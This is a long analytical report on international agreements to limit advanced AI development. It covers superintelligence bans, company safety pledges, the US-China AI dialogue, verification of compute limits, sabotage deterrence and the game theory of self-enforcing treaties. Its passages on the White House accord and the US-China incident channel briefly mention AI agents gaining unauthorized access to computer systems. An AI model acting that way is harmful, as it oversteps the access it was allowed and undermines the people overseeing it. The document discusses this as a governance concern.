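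### A one-sentence ban and a call for pacing

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a similar ban on developing superintelligence but leaves out the details. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports developing it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including researchers and public figures.

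The main difficulty is that nobody can ban superintelligence directly, because a regulator has to decide whether to allow a training run before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The statement sets no threshold, and nobody has the job of deciding when scientists agree. Its supporters can reply that a short text lets people agree on the aim while experts work out the rules. Scher and colleagues say their draft describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice. But people who would sign the statement might well reject a limit on home-made clusters or on research, so the signatures show support only for the aim.

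In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on the US Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a system a thousand times smarter than themselves. Wang asked researchers to leave the "default path", a much vaguer proposal than a ban.

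Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

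Companies have so far accepted the part of the proposal that places evaluators inside them, which doesn't slow them down or limit capability. The evaluators could still make a limit possible by shortening the time a firm can hide its progress, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. This would require that they be free to tell someone outside the company what they saw. A company might agree to have its models examined but not to have the results shared with rivals.

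Coordinating on pace is harder. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's permission. They would also want the agreement to cover Chinese developers, which is why international cooperation is on Amodei's list.

### Whether limits protect the companies already ahead

People often suspect that limits on AI development serve the companies already in the lead. That suspicion has some basis in the case of Amodei's company, Anthropic, which was tied for first place with OpenAI when he published his essay. If every developer slowed down by the same amount, Anthropic would stay near the top with less effort.

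But Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, although xAI was not in the lead. Pacing also does not have to preserve the ranking of developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, the leader waits at a safety threshold while the follower catches up, so the leader loses its advantage. Whether a pacing proposal protects incumbents therefore depends partly on whether it sets one capability level for everybody, which helps those behind, or slows everybody equally.

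The draft treaty looks worse by this test than one might expect. Companies could keep selling their existing models, but nobody could train a better one. The treaty's lower threshold would also affect quite small developers. A start-up would need approval for any training run above 10²² operations, which is about 2,800 hours on an H100 and would cost perhaps ten thousand dollars in rented computing. It would also have to deal with the paperwork, which a large company could handle more easily.

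The leading companies would still lose heavily from such a treaty, because their investors are paying for future models. Scher and colleagues list damage to industry and financial markets among its costs. Incumbents seem unlikely to choose the treaty for profit, even if they like its effect on newcomers. The charge that they support regulation for profit is more plausible for moderate rules, which burden small rivals and let the leaders carry on.

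### What companies have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

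The Seoul promise is the only commitment companies or governments have made so far that could stop a company from training a model because of the danger. Its weakness is that the companies set the thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with the promise, which made no exception for a close race, but nobody could penalise the company for it.

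Because the frameworks are public, outsiders could see that Anthropic had dropped its pledge and that OpenAI had given itself room to adjust its safeguards. This visibility may embarrass a company into keeping its word when the sacrifice is moderate, but probably not when the company believes it is about to lose the race.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It calls for the companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

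On 3 December, officials met the companies to discuss how to carry it out. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, took part for it. CNA (2026) lists the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
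- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary pledges. By February 2027, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline and still train its next model as fast as before. The example of models getting into other systems is also a kind of harm that companies already had reason to prevent after the Hugging Face attack.

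The auditors might help with pacing for the same reason Amodei's evaluators might, if their findings reach other companies or the government. An auditor that a company hires, pays and can dismiss is a weaker check than an inspector with its own powers. Still, the accord covers the main American competitors at once, so none of them has to fear undergoing audits that its rivals avoid.

### The dialogue and channel between Washington and Beijing

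The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI and to set up a line for reporting incidents. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent led the Chinese and American teams that laid the groundwork at trade talks a few days before the summit in Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive.

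The White House then published its account of the summit, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. According to this account, the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss what the technology might bring and what could go wrong, and would next meet by November. They had also agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that would greatly exceed human abilities.

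China calls it the China–US AI Dialogue, but the terms in its account are otherwise the same. A photo caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese news site Caixin, lists them as a channel for AI-related incidents, a dialogue on risks and benefits, and another round in November. The White House claimed both sides had agreed to use the American term, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

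Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, but neither of two news reports on the agreement describes restrictions on any AI system. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, and that Trump said on the same day that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

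Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could notify each other of serious incidents, each would need to make its own companies report them. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other and find technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher bar, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

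Under Triolo's standard, the two governments might use the channel fairly often, and each would learn something about the other's unreleased models. Under Chan's, it would be an emergency line that went unused for years if all went well. An emergency line could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little to reassure either side about how fast the other was developing AI.

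China has not accepted the channel as a substitute for a wider agreement. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the channel reflected the American preference for narrow safety measures over China's broader programme. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered that China was willing to talk to the United States but still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

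Six weeks later, the channel still seems to have been unfinished. On 11 November, Bessent said he hoped to build a risk-notification channel with China and to exchange standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Shared testing standards would go further than reporting accidents, because two countries that want to limit dangerous models must first be able to agree on which models are dangerous.

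### The Shenzhen meeting and the November talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

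These accounts are compatible but describe different commitments. Bessent's first phrase covers every military decision, while his second covers only major actions. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation. It also notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

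The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored. The agreement resembles one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which said that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action but is less exact about what it forbids.

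None of this limits AI development. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. A developer could train a far more capable model without breaking the agreement, and so could an army, provided that a person took part in the decision to use the model.

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. It still calls the announcement a change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the race. Trump had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according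 to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

His other remarks that week make it hard to know how serious he was about the guardrails. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. At the press conference where he announced them, he also argued for building more data centres in the United States. Xi's official account of the meeting mentioned neither chips nor the new American controls on them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and the White House had not yet published its own.

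The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. The two governments prepared for it through the same channel as the trade talks, again under Bessent and He. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place or what came of it.

A few days earlier, Abiri had argued that since the two governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, they should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A rule about that would be the first result of the dialogue to affect how companies develop AI, though it might not limit what they train.

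## What makes an agreement between two parties hold

No court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest. No promise of restraint is self-enforcing if the two parties play the prisoner's dilemma only once. If they face the same choice repeatedly, a party that cheats now can lose the other's restraint later, and that may be enough to stop it from cheating.

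### How long a breach can stay hidden

Let T be a party's payoff per period from racing alone, R its payoff if both restrain themselves, and P its payoff if both race. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now. Both parties follow a grim trigger, and the detection lag is k periods.

A party that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T for k periods and P in every period after that, worth ((1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP)/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

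δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs from the original prisoner's dilemma, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side, (T − R)/(T − P), is one half. If δ = 0.9, the agreement holds when the other side takes six periods to respond to cheating, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, but not when it takes seven, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Complying is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-period lag and 30.9 with a seven-period lag.

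The longest tolerable lag shrinks quickly as the temptation to cheat grows. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 5, it would fall from six periods to two. It also shrinks if the parties don't expect the game to last. With a one-in-ten chance each period that AGI arrives and ends the game, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the longest tolerable lag falls from six periods to three. Including what the cheater gains by reaching AGI first would shorten it further.

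In practice, the time it takes to detect a breach varies, so suppose inspectors have a fixed chance of catching a cheater in each period. With the original numbers, a chance of one in nine is enough to deter cheating, because the cheater has to escape detection repeatedly. Monitoring can therefore be quite poor in any one month and still deter a breach that takes years.

The formula assumes that the threat to race in return is believable, so it does not apply to a game of chicken.

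### When punishment comes too late

The formula also assumes that the other side can always return the game to joint racing, which may not be possible with AI. Breakout time is the time a party in breach needs to gain a lead that the others can no longer undo. If it is three periods in the example, and North then gets 5 per period forever, cheating is worth 50, compared with 30 for compliance. South might respond after four periods, which is within the limit of six, but by then it could no longer undo North's lead.

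An agreement between rivals who fear a decisive advantage can therefore hold only if the detection lag satisfies the formula and is shorter than breakout time. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that monitors who discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provide "information, not a warning".

Nobody knows the breakout time for superintelligence, or whether there is one, but it would depend on the number of chips used. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would need about twelve days. If a government withdrew from an agreement that let large data centres keep running, as even the draft by Scher and colleagues does, its rival might have only weeks to react.

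Part of the lag is political. An alarm in a data centre may be instant, but a government still has to believe it, persuade its allies and decide what to do.

### What monitors could observe

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report by the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most thorough study of the technical side of verification. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can split a training run across many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use the computers in question for secret work.

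Most of the methods concern hardware, because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The table summarises their assessment.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence agencies | Data centres, power supply, some undeclared sites | In use | Cannot reliably show what the chips compute |
| Security features already on chips | That a computation followed agreed rules | Available on some leading chips | Resistance to very sophisticated attacks needs study |
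| New features built into chips | The same, with rules tailored to a treaty | Several years away | A rival cannot fully check a finished chip without destroying it |
| Devices attached to data-centre networks | What data passed between machines | Perhaps months to build; cost and time at scale unknown | Needs close inspection of the whole site |
| Inspectors and staff interviews | What a site does and who works there | Comparatively quick to set up | Too unreliable to carry an agreement alone |

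Harack and colleagues describe a way for a state to prove that it follows the rules without handing over its secrets. Chips or network devices record each computation and turn the record into a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing them. The state gives these strings to the other side. Later it loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings and run the other side's tests on the data. Only the test results leave the data centre. The state can't substitute harmless data afterwards because the substitute wouldn't match the strings.

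The recorders only cover computers that the state has connected to the system. Both sides have to use satellites and spies to look for the rest, and they have to inspect the declared computers and monitor them continuously so that nobody bypasses the recorders.

According to Harack and colleagues, states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to start with satellites, inspectors and the features that some chips already have. Harack and colleagues are least hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons, where verification is very limited now and would still be limited after five years. The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military action falls into this category.

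The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs, is the obvious institution to copy. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of its methods for that purpose. The comparison is limited because a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original, whereas stolen enriched uranium is missing from the stock.

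A party could cheat in several ways, which call for different remedies. It could run a secret cluster, which intelligence agencies would have to detect. It could divide one training run among several companies or countries, which calls for joint accounting of computing power. It could also stay within the limit and rely on better algorithms, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research too. Daley adds that an existing model can gain new capabilities by spending longer on reasoning, without a new training run. Negotiators would need to revise the limits often, and both sides would have to agree each time.

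### Why openness can be dangerous

If monitoring makes agreements possible, one would expect states to accept a great deal of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they usually don't. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. The monitoring state rewards restraint with concessions and withdraws them if it learns of a breach. Leaving discounting aside, the first state keeps its word if

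chance of losing the reward × size of the reward ≥ chance of arming successfully × gain from being armed − cost of arming.

A state that is rewarded for not arming loses the reward if the other side catches it arming, or if it finishes arming, because everybody then notices. The reward can't be larger than what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. For the agreement to hold, the chance of detection has to be higher when a state can arm faster or would gain more from its new weapons.

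Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring had no side effects, the two states could always make a deal, even if the cheater could arm quickly and the other side would be slow to respond. With good enough monitoring, a breach would leave both where they would have been without a deal, so neither would risk anything by signing. This makes a short breakout time less worrying, because the danger comes from the cheater's head start, which instant detection would remove. But the result assumes that the deal hasn't made the other side slower to respond, for instance because its AI researchers have moved to other jobs.

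But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. The inspected state therefore limits how much it reveals, because past some point its rival might prefer exploiting what it has learned to keeping the deal. The monitoring state needs a minimum level of openness to trust that the other is complying. If that minimum is more than the inspected state will allow, there is no deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold if both states can arm.

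Iraq after the Gulf War is their starkest example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Washington took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and the two sides fought a war that a deal could have avoided.

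AI agreements are hard to verify without exposing sensitive information, because a cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work at the same time. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how much such mixed uses hinder cooperation. Daley applies this work to AI and places computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and serve one purpose, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or germs. To check a declared training run, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where its weak points are, which could help an attacker choose targets for sabotage.

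Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help an agreement hold. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that make compliance easier to check may also make espionage more effective, giving states more reason to refuse them. With AI, Daley worries about a loop in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restriction leaves doubts about compliance, and critics at home use those doubts to demand more access.

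Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic, expecting new tools to make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether they will. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that nobody has shown the methods would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement. Harack and colleagues also recommend a cheaper precaution, which is to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment so that inspectors are less likely to see it.

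How much doubt about compliance to tolerate is a political decision. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical measurement. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

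### A treaty that held and one that broke

The naval treaties between the world wars meet both conditions for an agreement. Under the Washington and London treaties, the great powers limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their large warships, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with holding back naval competition until the mid-1930s. A battleship took years to complete and its builders worked in the open, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. Because breakout was slow and detection fast, spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance.

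The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to making bombers, so checking compliance would have required regular inspections inside them. Britain refused these inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

A freeze on building very large data centres would resemble the naval treaties. A rule about what existing data centres may compute would be more like the failed limits on aircraft, because the same data centre can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. This is a reason to limit construction first, although existing data centres would remain and better algorithms would keep making them more useful.

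The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of that range, shows how negotiators can reduce how much each side must reveal. Satellites could miss the missiles' mobile launchers, so the treaty needed inspections. The United States first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. It later proposed close access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

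The treaty worked for years and then broke down. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. If the accusation was right, the breach fits the theory only in part, because American intelligence found the missile even without inspectors. The response was slow, however, with five years between the public accusation and the withdrawal. That delay was survivable because one new type of missile gave nobody an irreversible lead, but the same delay in an AI agreement might not be. The case is an imperfect test, because the United States also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

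A party can also openly stop taking part. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, one year after it invaded Ukraine. An AI agreement could likewise collapse because of a war unrelated to AI.

### Paying with technology

If negotiators can't make monitoring good enough, they can try to change the payoffs. For example, the leader can share technology with the laggard in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models this as a self-enforcing bargain.

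Two states do research, and each discovery has some chance of producing "transformative AI". The first state to reach it gains, and the other loses. Research also causes accidents that hurt both. Under a bargain between them, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, the race resumes permanently.

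The leader can then be sure of coming first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents. But when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the bargain holds only if the gap between the two is the right size. In one example, a developer gains 1 per period by coming first and loses 4 by coming second. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard. Both keep the bargain only when the gap is two discoveries.

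If a party loses only 1 by coming second, no gap between the leader and the laggard makes the agreement hold in this example. The laggard would willingly give up, but the leader doesn't fear a race enough to keep sharing. Higher stakes can therefore help an agreement hold, the reverse of the usual result.

Paying a laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing technology with it works. A laggard that takes money and stops research falls further behind every year, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing before that point. The leader foresees that too and stops paying even earlier, so the deal may never begin. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing remains credible.

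The bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader learns of it only if there is an accident. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries and expects a technology transfer at fixed intervals. The bargain holds in both extensions for some parameter values. A state that receives technology anyway often gains too little from secret research to justify doing it. However, Stafford and Trager test these cases separately and don't model what happens when neither side can observe the other's work.

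The historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build the bomb, and nine have done so. The treaty isn't the only reason so few have, since some of the others rely on a nuclear ally for protection. Some studies also find that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of these finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

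The bargain suits a laggard that can accept losing the race. It leaves the leader free to build transformative AI, and because the model ends there, nothing binds the leader after it wins. A government that believes the winner could destroy it would be unlikely to accept older software as compensation. The model also omits the possibility that the leader loses control of the AI it builds, except as one of the accidents that could happen during the race. The United States currently restricts China's access to its chips instead of sharing. A smaller bargain, in which China got more access in exchange for a limit it could easily keep, seems more realistic.

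### Threatening sabotage

The other way to change the payoffs is to make racing alone less attractive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner permanent dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the sabotage they have in mind would be cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on computing and energy facilities.

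In the repeated game, the threat of sabotage lowers T, the payoff from racing while the other party holds back. Suppose that successful sabotage would cut this payoff from 5 to 1. If sabotage worked half the time, racing alone would be worth 3 on average, the same as joint restraint, so a party would gain nothing by it. Sabotage could also come before breakout, whereas punishment afterward would be useless.

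MIRI's *Refining MAIM* sets out the only conditions under which the threat works. There must be a red line that the racing state's rival can monitor, and it must be crossed well before the feared outcome. The racing state must believe that its rival is able and willing to strike, and that the damage would outweigh what it hopes to gain. It must also weigh the two rationally.

Each condition is in doubt. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Deterrence therefore still requires verification, and probably makes it harder, because a state under threat of sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres.

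Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025). One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage "just isn't credible", since neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. A cyberattack would be less drastic, but the victim could repair the damage and start again. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions whether states could repeat the sabotage and whether leaders would order it.

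In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics of deterrence. They argue that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning its lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so governments should agree on red lines beforehand. This argument supports talks about red lines more strongly than it supports relying on the threat of sabotage. A false alarm could start the war that Katzke and Futerman list as a danger of racing.

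A later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes instead to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A government would have to decide how much resilience to build, because the better its data centres can withstand an attack, the less its rival can rely on sabotage to stop them.

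## Agreements among more than two parties

In an agreement between two parties, a party that has kept its word knows that the other is responsible for any breach. With three or more parties, it may not know who is responsible. Suppose North, South and East agree to limit training runs, and North then discovers a forbidden run on rented chips in a fourth country. The customer could be South, East, or a company acting without its government's knowledge. North has to find out which before it can respond, and that lengthens the detection lag.

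With more than two parties, punishing a breach can also harm those that complied. A two-party agreement can rest on each side's threat to resume racing if the other cheats. If South cheats and North resumes racing in response, East faces more danger even though it complied. East will therefore want North to overlook the breach, and South can count on that when deciding whether to cheat.

False accusations also matter more when an agreement has more parties. Suppose inspectors have a 2% chance per year of wrongly accusing any given party, and one accusation is enough to restart the race. An agreement between two parties would then last about 25 years on average, while an agreement among ten would last between five and six. A large agreement therefore needs penalties that affect only the guilty party, such as cutting off its chip supply.

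Parties that never sign an agreement may gain the most, because they enjoy the safety that signatories provide without sharing the burden. Barrett (1994) analysed this problem for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. No third party can enforce these treaties, and Barrett points out that nobody can force a country to join one or stop a member from withdrawing.

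### Why most parties may stay out

Under Barrett's test, a coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* lists the further condition that the agreement must be profitable for its members.

Suppose there are ten equal parties. A party that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives every party, including itself, a benefit of 1. No party restrains itself alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. Now suppose the members of a coalition decide together, once they know how many have joined, and restrain themselves only if that makes them better off.

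| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they don't restrain themselves) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

If one of the four members leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joins the four, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5, so a coalition of five would not last because each member would do better by leaving. Four parties therefore stay in and six stay out, and the ten together get 26, compared with 65 if all had joined.

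Karp and Zhao set out this version of the model in *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol* (2006) and conclude that such agreements are "effective only when they are unimportant". If restraint costs 9.5, all ten parties join, but their total gain is 5. If it costs 1.5, only two join and the total gain is 17, although it would be 85 if all ten joined. Lowering the cost of safety could therefore reduce the number of parties that join.

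This gloomy result assumes that a party thinking of leaving expects the others to stay. Karp and Zhao also consider "farsighted" states, which foresee how others will react. In the ten-party example, they could also sustain a coalition of eight. If one of the eight left, the remaining seven would get 3.5 each, less than the 4 they could get as outsiders to a coalition of four. They would therefore keep leaving until four remained. The first to leave would end up with 4, less than the 4.5 it had as a member.

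Two rival agreements, perhaps one led by the United States and one by China, would not solve the problem. For both to last, members must also not want to switch between them, which raises the number of conditions to eight. VoxEU reports that Barrett's result still holds with two agreements when there are many parties. AI may be an easier case because few states can train frontier models.

### When one outsider can cause the catastrophe

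In the example, six outsiders reduce the benefit of restraint but don't eliminate it. Pollution works roughly like this, but loss of control over AI may not. MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside an agreement could undo the benefit of every member's restraint.

Suppose each of ten parties loses 3.5 by restraining itself, and gains 10 if all ten do so but nothing if even one races. Full membership is stable, because a member that left would go from 6.5 to 0. It is also stable for all ten to race, because a party that restrained itself alone would lose 3.5 and gain nothing. This is an assurance game with ten players, and it requires far more trust than one with two. A party should restrain itself only if it sees at least a 35% chance that all nine others will. If they decide independently, each of the nine must be about 89% likely to do so, compared with 35% for a single rival.

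The example also assumes that everyone sees the danger. A government that is sure it can control superintelligence has no reason to fear its own project, and one such government is enough to ruin the agreement.

Partial membership can still help if a lone racer might avoid causing a catastrophe. If every racer had an independent 10% chance of causing one, the overall risk would be 65% with ten racers, 47% with six and 10% with one. The racers' resources also matter. An agreement could still prevent most of the danger without a hundred states that have no large data centres, but not without China.

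MIRI's plan for dealing with countries that don't join an agreement relies on how few companies can produce AI chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, no outsider could make state-of-the-art chips, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out.

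Better algorithms could let an outsider manage with fewer chips, and a few emigrating researchers could speed this up. MIRI expects that a state with few chips would take many years to catch up this way. That may be optimistic, because at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms would make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips in about four years. But an isolated state with few researchers would probably progress more slowly than the whole world does now.

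### Bringing outsiders in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the best-known success among environmental treaties, limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Every member state of the United Nations has joined it. The simple coalition model can't explain this universal membership, but it leaves out several mechanisms that the protocol included.

One was a minimum-participation clause, under which the protocol would take effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Such a clause matters because states usually have to promise a definite amount of restraint before they know who else will join. In the ten-party example, no state would join under those conditions, because staying out saves 3.5 and loses only 1. But if the agreement required all ten, a state that refused would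 get 0 instead of 6.5. Karp and Zhao note that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases also had such a clause.

A state might doubt that the others would carry out the threat. If it refused to join, the other nine would still get 5.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to waive the clause. Requiring everyone to join also gives each state a veto, which it can use to demand payment. For AI, it would make more sense for the clause to count chips than states, as the Montreal clause counted consumption.

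Trade penalties discourage states from staying out. Suppose each member stops trading with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.4 for each member. With six members, an outsider loses 2.4, less than the 2.5 it gains by staying out. With seven, it loses 2.8, so it joins, and with eight members nobody wants to leave. With a minimum-participation clause set at eight, no state would start restraining itself until the penalties were strong enough to hold the coalition together. The Montreal Protocol's members stopped buying CFCs from outsiders, and later stopped selling to them.

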